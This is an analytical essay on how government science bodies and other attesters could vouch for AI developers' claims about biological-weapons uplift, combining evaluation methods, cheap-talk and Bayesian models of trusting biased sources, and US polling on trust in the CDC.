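# Whom the Public Believes About AI and Biological Weapons: Trust in Government Science Bodies as Verifiers

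## Why claims about AI and biological weapons need someone to vouch for them

An AI biorisk claim is a statement that an AI system does or does not make it easier to cause harm with a pathogen or toxin. AI developers make such claims when they release a model, and government testers and outside researchers make them too. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), arguing that models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. RAND, the American research organisation that published their paper, released another report in August 2026, but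 its lead author, Steph Guerra, thinks that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

Ordinary readers cannot check claims about AI and biological weapons themselves, because developers and governments withhold much of the evidence, often for good reason. Readers have to rely on somebody who has seen it.

These claims mostly concern uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with other available tools, such as a search engine. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Uplift also comes in degrees. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risk, contrasts biology with computer hacking. A model can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on a computer, whereas someone planning a biological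 attack still has to obtain materials and make the laboratory work succeed. SecureBio therefore expects danger to emerge along a spectrum, with no single clear threshold.

In a hypothetical case, a company called Larkfield announces that its newest model gives people with no real laboratory training meaningful extra help towards making a dangerous virus. Larkfield publishes this conclusion in a short summary but withholds the tasks it set and the transcripts of what the model told people.

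### How testers measure uplift

The cheapest method is to give the model a fixed set of questions, on virology or on why an experiment failed, and compare its score with that of human experts. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a June 2025 review of eight developers' tests, found that publicly described question sets were the most common kind of test and that models soon reached top scores on them. It was uncertain what a top score implied about real weapons. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe SecureBio's own work as an attempt to go beyond testing whether a model knows biology and find out whether it makes anyone more able to do harm.

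In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to use either a model or only the internet, set both groups the same tasks, and compare the results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants could use leading models with the safety filters off, and 76 had only the internet. Four people with the models and five without them completed the core tasks. With so few finishers, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled results across all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance)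 to 2.62.

Trials on paper or on screen have produced much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for some sets. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

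These figures are compatible. The models of mid-2025 evidently helped much more with written tasks than with laboratory work, and models have improved so much since then that the laboratory result of Hong and colleagues is a poor guide to current ones. But the range of results matters for Larkfield's announcement, because "meaningful uplift" might be based on a fourfold gain in written answers or a slight advantage in the laboratory, and the public would be right to react differently to each.

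Developers also ask specialists to test a model directly. A virologist, for example, might spend hours trying to get real help from it and then judge whether the advice would have worked. This can reveal things that a question set misses, but it relies on a handful of people. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, examined Anthropic's conclusion that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model could not replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers found that the conclusion depended mostly on human judgement, possibly that of fewer than ten experts. Only three had given feedback on help with chemical weapons.

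Official American guidance on all this is still in draft. The federal standards agency, NIST, is taking comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the agency now uses.)

### Why the decisive details stay secret

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if published. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, gives as examples detailed instructions for acquiring a weapon or carrying out a critical part of an attack, and little-known details about particular pathogens.

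A realistic uplift test is likely to contain a lot of this material. Larkfield's tasks would show which steps its experts consider hard, and a transcript in which a novice got past those steps with the model's help would be close to a set of instructions. So the stronger Larkfield's evidence of uplift is, the more dangerous it would be to publish. A developer that found no uplift would have less dangerous transcripts, though its task list could still be useful to someone trying to make a weapon.

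Redacted examples give readers limited help in checking claims about AI and biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a test question that asks for a way to enhance a characteristic of a pathogen by genetic modification. They black out the characteristic, the pathogen, the gene and about 600 words of protocol. Readers can still see the form of the question and that it ranks in the 54th percentile for difficulty, but they can't tell whether the answer would have worked.

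Companies also withhold information for reasons other than safety. In a published report on the risk that one of its models might commit sabotage, Anthropic explained that it had removed some text because it would increase the risk of misuse and other text because it was commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate, but an outsider who cannot read a missing passage has to take the company's word for which one applies.

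Governments also withhold information. UK AISI has said that its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods. When it released its first test results in May 2024, it called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow, and Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) did not identify their developers. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that, before that first public report on trends, the institute had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies.

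### What a reader can check

A careful reader can check a lot in a good summary. McCaslin and colleagues list 28 things that a report on a question set should disclose, including the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during testing and the people the testers compared the model with. A developer should also state which scores would count for or against a dangerous capability, and whether it chose those thresholds before running the test. If Larkfield leaves these out, a reader can count the omission against it.

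Outsiders can sometimes find a flaw from public text alone. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 noticed that Anthropic told human participants in one design task to spend no more than two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens (the units of text a model processes). They priced the tokens at $50 and the humans' time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. The test may therefore have understated the model's ability. The reviewers still agreed, on the public evidence, that the model probably fell short of Anthropic's threshold.

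But McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could meet their reporting standard with a badly flawed evaluation, provided it described the flaws. Readers of Larkfield's summary cannot tell whether the tasks resembled a real route to a weapon, whether the graders marked the answers correctly, or whether the unpublished transcripts support the published sentence. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies in other industries have abused similar latitude. Volkswagen manipulated its diesel emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

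### What an attester would have to see and say

An attester is a body that has seen evidence withheld from the public and says publicly what that evidence shows. Its statement is an attestation. McCaslin and colleagues use "attestation" in this sense when they recommend that a developer leave hazardous details out of its report, give them to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement alongside the results.

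To vouch for Larkfield's claim, an attester would need to see at least the following:

- the complete tasks and marking scheme
- the transcripts, including those of people who failed, and the records of the comparison group
- the version of the model that Larkfield tested, and whether its safeguards were on (SecureBio notes that some newer models score below older ones because they refuse risky questions)
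- any tests that Larkfield ran and did not report
- answers to follow-up questions, which the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 also consider part of the minimum.

The attestation should set out what the attester saw, what it asked for and did not get, and who decided the scope. It should name the threshold, because thresholds change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The attester should state whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion and how sure it is. It should also disclose who paid for the review and whether the developer could change the wording. It would also help if the attester said whether it thinks the withheld passages should have been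 withheld, as Anthropic has asked reviewers of its redacted text to do.

Something like this already exists outside biology. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on AI automating research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published its original review and an updated one, each with an appended account of its procedure. The *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* lists the private material METR considered, including five passages redacted from the public version of the report and an internal review of the report.

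Outside review of AI's biological risks lags behind review of its other risks. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong reviewers called this highly concerning because the company had sent a near-final version of the model to third parties to review for other dangers. More generally, SecureBio observes that evaluators' access varies by developer, that companies often set the scope of testing, and that nothing obliges them to act on the results.

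### Who could do it

Health agencies have the longest experience with disease. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks in the United States and leads the federal response to them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and conducts medical research. By law, this includes work on viruses with significant potential to cause a pandemic, according to the *Interagency Agreement* between the U.S. Department of War and NIH.

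Two government bodies work mainly on testing AI models. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, evaluates models for the US Commerce Department. UK AISI, its British counterpart, has about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, among them weapons inspectors and public health researchers, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The two have also tested models jointly, according to NIST.

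Intelligence and defence agencies know things about hostile states and terrorist groups that laboratory tests cannot reveal. These agencies include the National Security Agency and the Department of War's office for chemical and biological defence. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with CAISSI and the federal cybersecurity agency.

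The National Academies are private, congressionally chartered societies of leading American scientists, engineers and doctors that convene expert committees to answer questions for the government. JASON is a much smaller group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, often on classified matters.

Nongovernmental groups such as RAND, SecureBio and METR study or test AI models. They have the technical skill, but they see a developer's private evidence only if the developer agrees.

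### Trust, trustworthiness and the audience

Trust is an audience's willingness to rely on a body, and trustworthiness is whether the body deserves that reliance. People can trust a body that doesn't deserve it, as Volkswagen's customers did when they believed its emissions figures. A body that vouches for claims scrupulously may also find that half the country ignores it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists building trust as one aim of publishing the institute's results. That is a reasonable aim, but only the quality of the testing can make the institute trustworthy.

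Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the public to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. He spoke to Bettelheim and Owens (2026) for *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* after Anthropic disclosed five cases of possible misuse of its models for biological weapons work. A national security review will reassure only people who believe the reviewer, and Larkfield's attester would have to address several audiences.

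American partisans may judge a federal agency by the president who appointed its head. Legislators can demand evidence, but they do not always get it. In a letter about security incidents at Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not fully answered questions about the prompts it gave its models and what the models' reasoning showed. Specialists can follow the methods and often already have a view. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

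American agencies' decisions affect people in other countries, who have no vote over those agencies. According to SecureBio, US officials were worried about the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model and raised their concerns in informal talks. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide.

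## Theory: when a statement about hidden evidence should change a listener's mind

When an attester announces that Larkfield's transcripts support its conclusion, outsiders have nothing to check the announcement against. The attester could have announced the opposite just as easily. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and they have studied for more than forty years when a sensible listener should take them seriously.

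### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows something and a listener who has to act on it, where the two want somewhat different actions. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The listener can learn more when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

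Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, and it fits Larkfield's case well. Suppose the danger of Larkfield's model is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The public wants precautions that match the danger, and the attester always wants them higher by some amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the precautions it wants and those it gets.

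Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the public believed precise reports, the attester would add 0.1 to each of them. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the attester would add more, and precise reports would soon be uninformative. The most informative report the public can still believe is whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The public then sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An attester that sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting.

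With two ranges, the dividing line falls at ½ − 2*b*. At a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero, and the attester can no longer say anything useful. The lower range is narrower, so "below 0.3" locates the danger much more precisely than "above 0.3" does. An attester inclined to exaggerate therefore conveys more when it reassures than when it warns.

Wolitzky points out that every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores whatever the speaker says and the speaker therefore has no reason to say anything informative. An agency that half the country has stopped listening to may be stuck in something like this equilibrium, and better laboratory work alone would not change that.

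Some of what an attester publishes is more than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. A redacted test question that outsiders can inspect comes close to verifiable disclosure, but the sentence "the transcripts support the conclusion" does not.

The credibility of a statement also depends on who hears it. An attester might want more caution than the AI industry does and less than biosecurity campaigners do. In private, it would be tempted to exaggerate the danger to the industry and play it down to the campaigners, but in public both hear the same statement. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, found that a speaker can sometimes communicate credibly in public when private messages would convey nothing to one or both audiences.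 Wolitzky describes how the reverse can happen when one audience shares the speaker's aims and the other's are very different. A public statement may then convey nothing, although a private briefing would still inform the friendly audience.

### Why anyone believes a stranger

Most people know nothing about the staff of the American and British government institutes that test AI models. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked when voters who know so little about a speaker should believe what they are told. *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) sets out a model in which a listener must choose between two options, and a speaker, who may lie, tells her that one is better or worse than the other. She is unsure whether the speaker knows anything relevant or shares her interests. A knowledgeable speaker tells the truth if their interests align and lies if they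 conflict.

If nothing else keeps the speaker honest, the speaker can persuade the listener only if she thinks the speaker might be knowledgeable and more likely than not shares her interests. These are minimum conditions. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that Larkfield's model is dangerous, and would support restrictions only if she thought the chance was above 50%. A warning from a knowledgeable attester would change her choice only if she were at least 80% sure that the attester shared her interests.

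Outside forces can make up for what a listener doesn't know about the speaker. Lupia lists penalties for lying, verification (a chance that the truth will replace a false statement) and something the listener can see the speaker give up in order to speak. A review of *The Democratic Dilemma*, the book in which Lupia and McCubbins developed the theory, gives the example of jurors, who tend to believe witnesses they have never met because lawyers will cross-examine the witnesses and lying under oath may lead to prosecution. An inspector with security clearance who re-marked a random sample of an attester's transcripts could give listeners a similar reason to believe the attester.

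In this model, persuasion depends on what the listener believes about the speaker, whether or not it is true, so a charming but ignorant speaker could persuade her to make a bad choice.

### Why a biased adviser can be useful

The public may not need an attester with no leanings. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that under some reasonable conditions a rational decision maker should seek out biased advice, even when it is no easier to obtain than neutral advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. A biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation warns a leader of trouble in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. For example, a president learns a great deal when a general who has always favoured intervention advises against one.

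The general has made a statement against expected interest, meaning one the audience would not expect given the speaker's politics or incentives. Whether a statement qualifies depends on what the audience believes about the speaker, so two audiences may disagree.

The best adviser for learning the truth may be the wrong one for convincing others. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, extended Calvert's model to a policy maker who needs parliament's approval. Suppose a minister wants to impose a costly safeguard on AI models. Its benefit is uncertain and could be anywhere from −1 to +1. Each person adds a personal leaning to the benefit and supports the safeguard if the total is positive. The minister leans +0.4 and the decisive member of parliament leans −0.5.

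An adviser who shares the minister's leaning recommends the safeguard whenever the uncertain part is above −0.4. From that recommendation, parliament can infer only that the uncertain part averages 0.3, so the decisive member votes no. An adviser with a leaning of −0.2 recommends the safeguard only when the uncertain part is above 0.2. Parliament can then infer an average of 0.6, which is enough to win the vote. But this more reluctant adviser will also reject some safeguards that the minister would have wanted.

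### How far an alarm should move a listener

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a statement is as evidence. It is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the listener's prior odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Two hypothetical listeners, Anna and Ben, both think there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that Larkfield's model gives untrained people meaningful help. Calder, an imaginary biosecurity institute whose donors worry about engineered pandemics, examines the transcripts and raises the alarm.

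Anna thinks Calder would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Her likelihood ratio is 9, so she moves from 20% to 69%. Ben agrees about the 90% but thinks Calder would also raise the alarm 70% of the time if there were no danger. His ratio is about 1.3, so he moves from 20% to only 24%. Ben need not be stupid or hostile to science to give the warning little weight. He accepts that Calder would very likely warn of a real danger, but he doubts it would stay quiet if there were none.

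Giving Ben more evidence of Calder's expertise would therefore do little, but verification would help. If he thought an inspector had a 50% chance of correcting a false statement before it reached him, the same alarm would bring his estimate to 40%.

Suppose a government Trade Office, whose minister wants the AI industry to grow, has also seen the evidence. Ben suspects it of holding back alarms. He thinks it would raise one 30% of the time if the danger were real and 5% if not, so it would miss most real dangers. Yet an alarm from it has a likelihood ratio of 6 and would raise the probability he gives the danger from 20% to 60%. Reassurance would lower that probability only to about 16%, because he thinks the office would probably reassure the public even if the danger were real.

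Calder is the better source of reassurance. If it examined the transcripts and found nothing to worry about, Ben's estimate would drop from 20% to about 8%. So alarms and reassurances need different attesters, at least for Ben, and a government that picks only one in advance is in effect choosing which of the two he will believe.

### Pairing attesters with opposite leanings

Nobody knows in advance how the evidence will turn out, which is the main argument for appointing both bodies. If Ben treats their statements as independent, his own assumptions imply these results:

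| What the two bodies announce | Ben's belief afterwards | How often Ben expects this |
|---|---|---|
| Both raise the alarm | 66% | 8% |
| Calder raises the alarm, the Trade Office reassures | 19% | 66% |
| Calder reassures, the Trade Office raises the alarm | 33% | 2% |
| Both reassure | 6% | 24% |

Together, the two bodies can move Ben a long way in either direction, which neither could do alone. Their agreement also narrows the gap between Ben and Anna. After Calder's alarm alone, they are 45 points apart. If Anna sees the Trade Office as Ben does, both alarms together take her to 93%, 27 points above him.

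The gain is smaller than it may look. Most of the movement to 66% comes from the Trade Office, whose alarm would have taken Ben to 60% without Calder. Ben also expects each body to say what he would have predicted about two times in three, and when that happens, his view barely changes.

Ben's sums also treat the two bodies' habits as fixed, but real advisers adapt to their audience and to each other. *A model of expertise (2001)* allows for this adaptation. In it, a decision maker consults two experts in turn. Consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed, but never if they lean the same way. When the biases are opposed, letting the experts rebut each other may even reveal the whole truth. This is a reason to let paired attesters answer each other in public instead of filing separate reports.

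Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, found that a second adviser can do harm. In their model, a leader can consult an aligned adviser who knows less, a biased one who knows more, or both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may have to drop the aligned adviser to keep the better-informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the better-informed adviser instead.

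Another approach is to divide the question between two speakers, with each reporting only on the aspect in which it has no stake. Wolitzky describes a result by the economist Marco Battaglini showing that the two reports together can reveal everything if the problem has at least two dimensions and the speakers are biased in different directions. Calder, for example, might have strong views about how much regulation AI needs but none about whether the graders marked Larkfield's laboratory protocols correctly. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi later found that full revelation fails when there are limits on what the truth could be, so it is realistic to hope only for partial success.

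### How the same report can push listeners apart

Calder's alarm moved Anna and Ben by very different amounts, but in the same direction. A third listener might think Calder covers up real dangers and invents false ones, so it would raise the alarm 40% of the time if the danger were real and 60% if it were not. The alarm would lower that listener's belief in the danger from 20% to 14%. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) examines a similar effect in elections, where negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's good opinion. Other researchers had read this as motivated reasoning, but the paper shows that it can arise in a model of rational choice.

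Listeners also revise their opinion of the speaker. Suppose someone is unsure whether Anna or Ben is right about Calder and gives each view an even chance. If she initially puts the probability of danger at 20%, Calder's alarm raises it to 36%. It also raises her suspicion that Calder is alarmist from 50% to 74%, because an alarmist body would be more likely to warn about something she considers improbable. A second listener who has the same doubts about Calder but initially puts the danger at 80% ends up only 54% suspicious. Both reasoned correctly from the same report, yet they now disagree about Calder, as they did not before. Because the sceptic now trusts Calder less, its next alarm will change her mind less.

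Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that public information, such as evidence that issues are correlated, can drive rational people towards opposite extremes on several issues at once. Suppose one listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the danger is real and a 60% chance that Calder is honest. Another puts both chances at 40%, and each treats the two questions as independent. They then learn that either the danger is real and Calder is honest, or neither is true, perhaps because Calder has staked its whole reputation on the warning. The first listener rises to 69% on both questions and the second falls to 31%. But Danenberg also proves that some stronger forms of polarisation are inconsistent with Bayesian reasoning.

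*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) raises a more serious problem for pairing. People in its model never observe the truth directly. They decide which sources to trust by comparing each one's reports with their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume is unbiased.

People who know little about a subject can greatly overestimate a biased source if they judge it by how well it agrees with them. If a woman's hunches about biological risk have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth, even a perfect source will have a correlation of only 0.1 with her hunches. If her hunches also have a correlation of 0.05 with her party's line, a source that knows nothing and repeats that line will match them at 0.05. She will conclude that it is half as accurate as a perfect source. People are prone to this error on AI biorisk because few of them have relevant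 experience and a year without an attack proves little about what the models can do.

Gentzkow and colleagues find that exposure to a range of sources can correct such errors, but can also leave trust and polarisation unchanged or make them worse. If each party's supporters adopt one of the two bodies, the usual split between Calder and the Trade Office would give both parties an expert. Disagreement in the model is generally small when everyone hears the same unbiased source, even if the listeners are biased. Pairing therefore looks like a second-best arrangement for a country that cannot agree on a neutral attester.

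### Do people reason like this?

The percentages here are invented, and nobody thinks in numbers as exact as Ben's. Real listeners may also make systematic mistakes. For example, the undecided listener who started at 20% could conclude from the alarm that Calder is probably alarmist, then discount the same alarm because it came from an alarmist. She would be counting one piece of evidence twice, and would end at 29% instead of 36%.

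The case for pairing can hold even if listeners do much of the arithmetic badly, though. It requires them to know roughly which way a body leans and to give more weight to statements that go against that lean, and experiments can test whether they do. It would fail if people simply believed whoever agreed with them. It would also weaken if attesters learned to exploit it. A body known for muting alarms could stage an occasional alarm to look independent, and Ben would then be wrong to give that alarm a ratio of 6.

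### When both attesters rely on the same evidence

Ben reached 66% by treating the two alarms as independent. If he thinks there is a one in ten chance that the Trade Office repeated Calder's conclusion, hearing both alarms takes him only to 45%. If he thinks the chance is one in four, he gets to 35%. The drop is steep because he thinks the Trade Office rarely raises alarms on its own, so even a modest chance of copying becomes a good explanation for this one.

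Copying is easy to rule out if the bodies reach their conclusions separately and publish the dates. Relying on the same test results is harder to avoid. If Larkfield designed the tasks and supplied the transcripts, any flaws in them affect both attesters' conclusions. Suppose Larkfield's tests would indicate danger 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and no number of honest attesters reading the same results could justify raising Ben's estimate above 50%. For the same reason, when the American and British institutes test a model jointly, their agreement should count for less than agreement between two separate tests. A second attester would add more by setting its own tasks and recruiting its own novices, but that takes far more time and access than reading Larkfield's file.

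## Surveys of American trust in health agencies and scientists

How much a warning swayed Anna and Ben depended on what they already thought of the body that issued it. The polling company Gallup has asked Americans to rate the CDC since 2003, and the Pew Research Center has tracked their confidence in scientists since 2016. Such polls cover vaccines, health advice and job performance, not AI models or weapons, but they are still a good guide to how Americans might respond if a federal health agency vouched for Larkfield's claim.

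### Two falls in trust

KFF, a nonprofit that researches health policy, found in March 2020 that 85% of Americans, including 90% of Republicans, trusted the CDC for reliable information about the coronavirus. Years of argument over COVID-19 followed, including over where the virus came from. KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025) reports that by September 2023 only 40% of Republicans trusted the agency, while 88% of Democrats still did. The partisan gap, meaning the share of Democrats who trust a body minus the share of Republicans who do, had reached 48 percentage points.

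Democrats' trust in the CDC fell after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. His health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former anti-vaccine activist, overhauled the agency's leadership and narrowed its vaccine recommendations. In April 2025, 70% of Democrats trusted the CDC's vaccine information, according to a KFF poll of 1,380 adults described in CIDRAP's *US poll finds shifting vaccine trust amid health agency overhauls*. By September, the share had fallen to 64%. Republicans' trust rose to 51% in April, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*, but fell to 39% by September, according to Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years*.

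KFF (2026) polled 1,426 adults between 13 and 20 January 2026 and found that 47% had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust in the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines. The share was 55% among Democrats, 46% among independents and 43% among Republicans. Earlier that month the administration had announced a shorter schedule of childhood vaccines, and Kennedy had predicted that the change would rebuild trust. Among people who had heard about the new schedule, 53% said it made them trust federal health agencies less and 14% said it made them trust the agencies more.

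The figures of 85% in 2020 and 47% in 2026 are not quite comparable, because the 2020 question was about the coronavirus and the 2026 question was about vaccines. Hamel and Kearney (2026) note on KFF's chart in *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust* that the wording changes over time.

Gallup's ratings of the CDC's performance show the same two falls as KFF's surveys, so the falls are real, though changes in KFF's wording may have affected the size it measured. The share of Americans who thought the agency was doing an excellent or good job dropped from 64% in 2019 to 40% in 2021 and stayed about there until 2024. It then fell to 31% in 2025 and to a record low of 26% in September 2026, as Adkins (2026) reports in *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*. Republicans account for the first drop, as their share fell from 70% to 16%, and Democrats for the second, as theirs fell from 65% in 2024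 to 20% in 2026.

### Which party trusts the CDC more?

A poll in spring 2026 found a much larger change than KFF had. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and de Beaumont Foundation's *One Year In* (2026) reports the answers of 2,205 adults polled between 19 March and 1 April. Asked how much they "CURRENTLY trust the recommendations of" the CDC for improving "health in general", 12% said "a great deal" and 38% "somewhat", a total of 50%. In March 2025, those two answers totalled 77% among 3,343 adults, according to the same organisations' *A View from 100 Days* (2025).

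According to a press release, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026), the figure fell in a year from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to 47% among independents. Among Republicans it rose from 63% to 67%, a change that could be due to chance. Democrats went from 29 points above Republicans to 33 points below them.

KFF found nothing like this in January or in a later poll published in the summer of 2026. In the later poll, KFF asked about reliable health information in general, and Democrats were still ahead.

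| Poll | What people judged | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, January 2026 | CDC's vaccine information | 47% | 55% | 46% | 43% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, March–April 2026 | CDC's health recommendations | 50% | 34% | 47% | 67% |
| KFF, summer 2026 | CDC's health information | 51% | 58% | not given | 49% |
| Gallup in Adkins, September 2026 | CDC's job performance | 26% | 20% | not given | 32% |

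Timing cannot explain the difference between the KFF and Harvard results, since KFF polled both before and after Harvard did. The subject of vaccines cannot explain much of it either, because when KFF asked about health information more broadly, both parties' figures rose slightly and Democrats' remained higher.

The treatment of leaners, people who call themselves independent but usually side with one party, is a more plausible explanation for the gap, but it can't be the main one. The Harvard poll counted leaners as partisans. KFF seems to have left most of them among its independents, who made up about a third of its January sample, compared with about a sixth of Harvard's. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182*, 29% of adults are Republicans and another 17% lean Republican. Even if all those leaners trusted the CDC, adding them to KFF's Republicans would raise the Republican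 figure only from 43% to 64%, still short of Harvard's 67%. For the combined figure for Democrats and Democratic leaners to fall to 34%, only about 4% of the leaners could trust the CDC, yet 46% of KFF's independents as a whole did.

The answer scales differ too. "Somewhat" sounds like less trust than "a fair amount", and in the Harvard poll, 67% of Republicans expressed trust, including 50% who chose "somewhat". If half of those who chose "somewhat" would not have chosen "a fair amount", Republican trust would have been 42%, almost exactly KFF's figure. But the same adjustment lowers Democratic trust from 34% to 21%, even further from KFF's 55%.

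In spring 2025, Harvard's figure for Democrats was 22 points higher than the one KFF obtained a few weeks later, but in 2026 it was 21 points lower than KFF's January figure. A fixed difference in wording or scale would have shifted Harvard's figure in the same direction both times, so either the Harvard questionnaire or Democrats' understanding of it must have changed.

Both probably changed. In 2025 the trust question came near the start, right after one about whether people felt mostly positive or negative about the same agencies, and before any mention of Trump. In 2026 people first said how much they had trusted the CDC before Trump took office, then whether the new leaders under his administration had made them trust federal health agencies more or less, and only then rated the CDC as it now was. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University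 of Pennsylvania, said this order "increases the likelihood of polarized partisan answers" (quoted in Grabenstein, 2026, *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*).

The two polls from early 2026 fit her criticism well. Their national figures are within three points of each other, and their figures for independents are within one. Only the partisans differ, with Democrats lower and Republicans higher in the Harvard poll, as one would expect if the earlier questions reminded people which side they were on.

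But the word "recommendations" may explain part of the result. A Democrat could believe the CDC's count of measles cases and still reject its vaccine schedule. By spring 2026 the schedule was a partisan issue, with 65% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats in the Harvard poll favouring recommendations for fewer childhood vaccines. Asking people whether they trusted the CDC's recommendations was therefore close to asking whether they agreed with them. A split sample, in which half the respondents rated the CDC before any mention of Trump, would show how much each explanation contributes.

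Gallup also found a reversal, which suggests that Harvard's question order does not fully explain it. Republicans rated the CDC 12 points higher than Democrats did in September 2026, whereas Democrats rated it 46 points higher in 2024. Only about 600 of Gallup's 1,000 respondents rated the CDC, so the exact size of the Republican lead is uncertain. Respondents who rate an agency's job performance, like those asked about its recommendations, may also be judging the people in charge.

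Democrats have therefore lost nearly all of their old lead on each of these measures. Republicans now lead on questions about the CDC's advice or performance, but not on questions about its information. An attestation is information, so KFF's wording is closer to what Larkfield's attester would be doing. But most people would hear the attestation in a news report that named the health secretary, with the president's critics and supporters already commenting, rather than in the neutral setting of a KFF interview. So Harvard's question order may resemble how people would hear such an announcement fairly well, even if it is a poor way to measure a trend.

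### Why opinion follows the administration

In Lupia's model, a speaker has to seem both knowledgeable and on the listener's side to be believed, which helps explain these swings. The scientific knowledge inside a large agency does not usually change much between elections, but a voter's sense of whose side the agency is on can change in weeks. In the Harvard poll, 55% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats agreed that federal health agencies under their new leadership had represented "the interests of people like me". Similarly, 60% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats agreed that the agencies' recommendations followed the best available scientific evidence.

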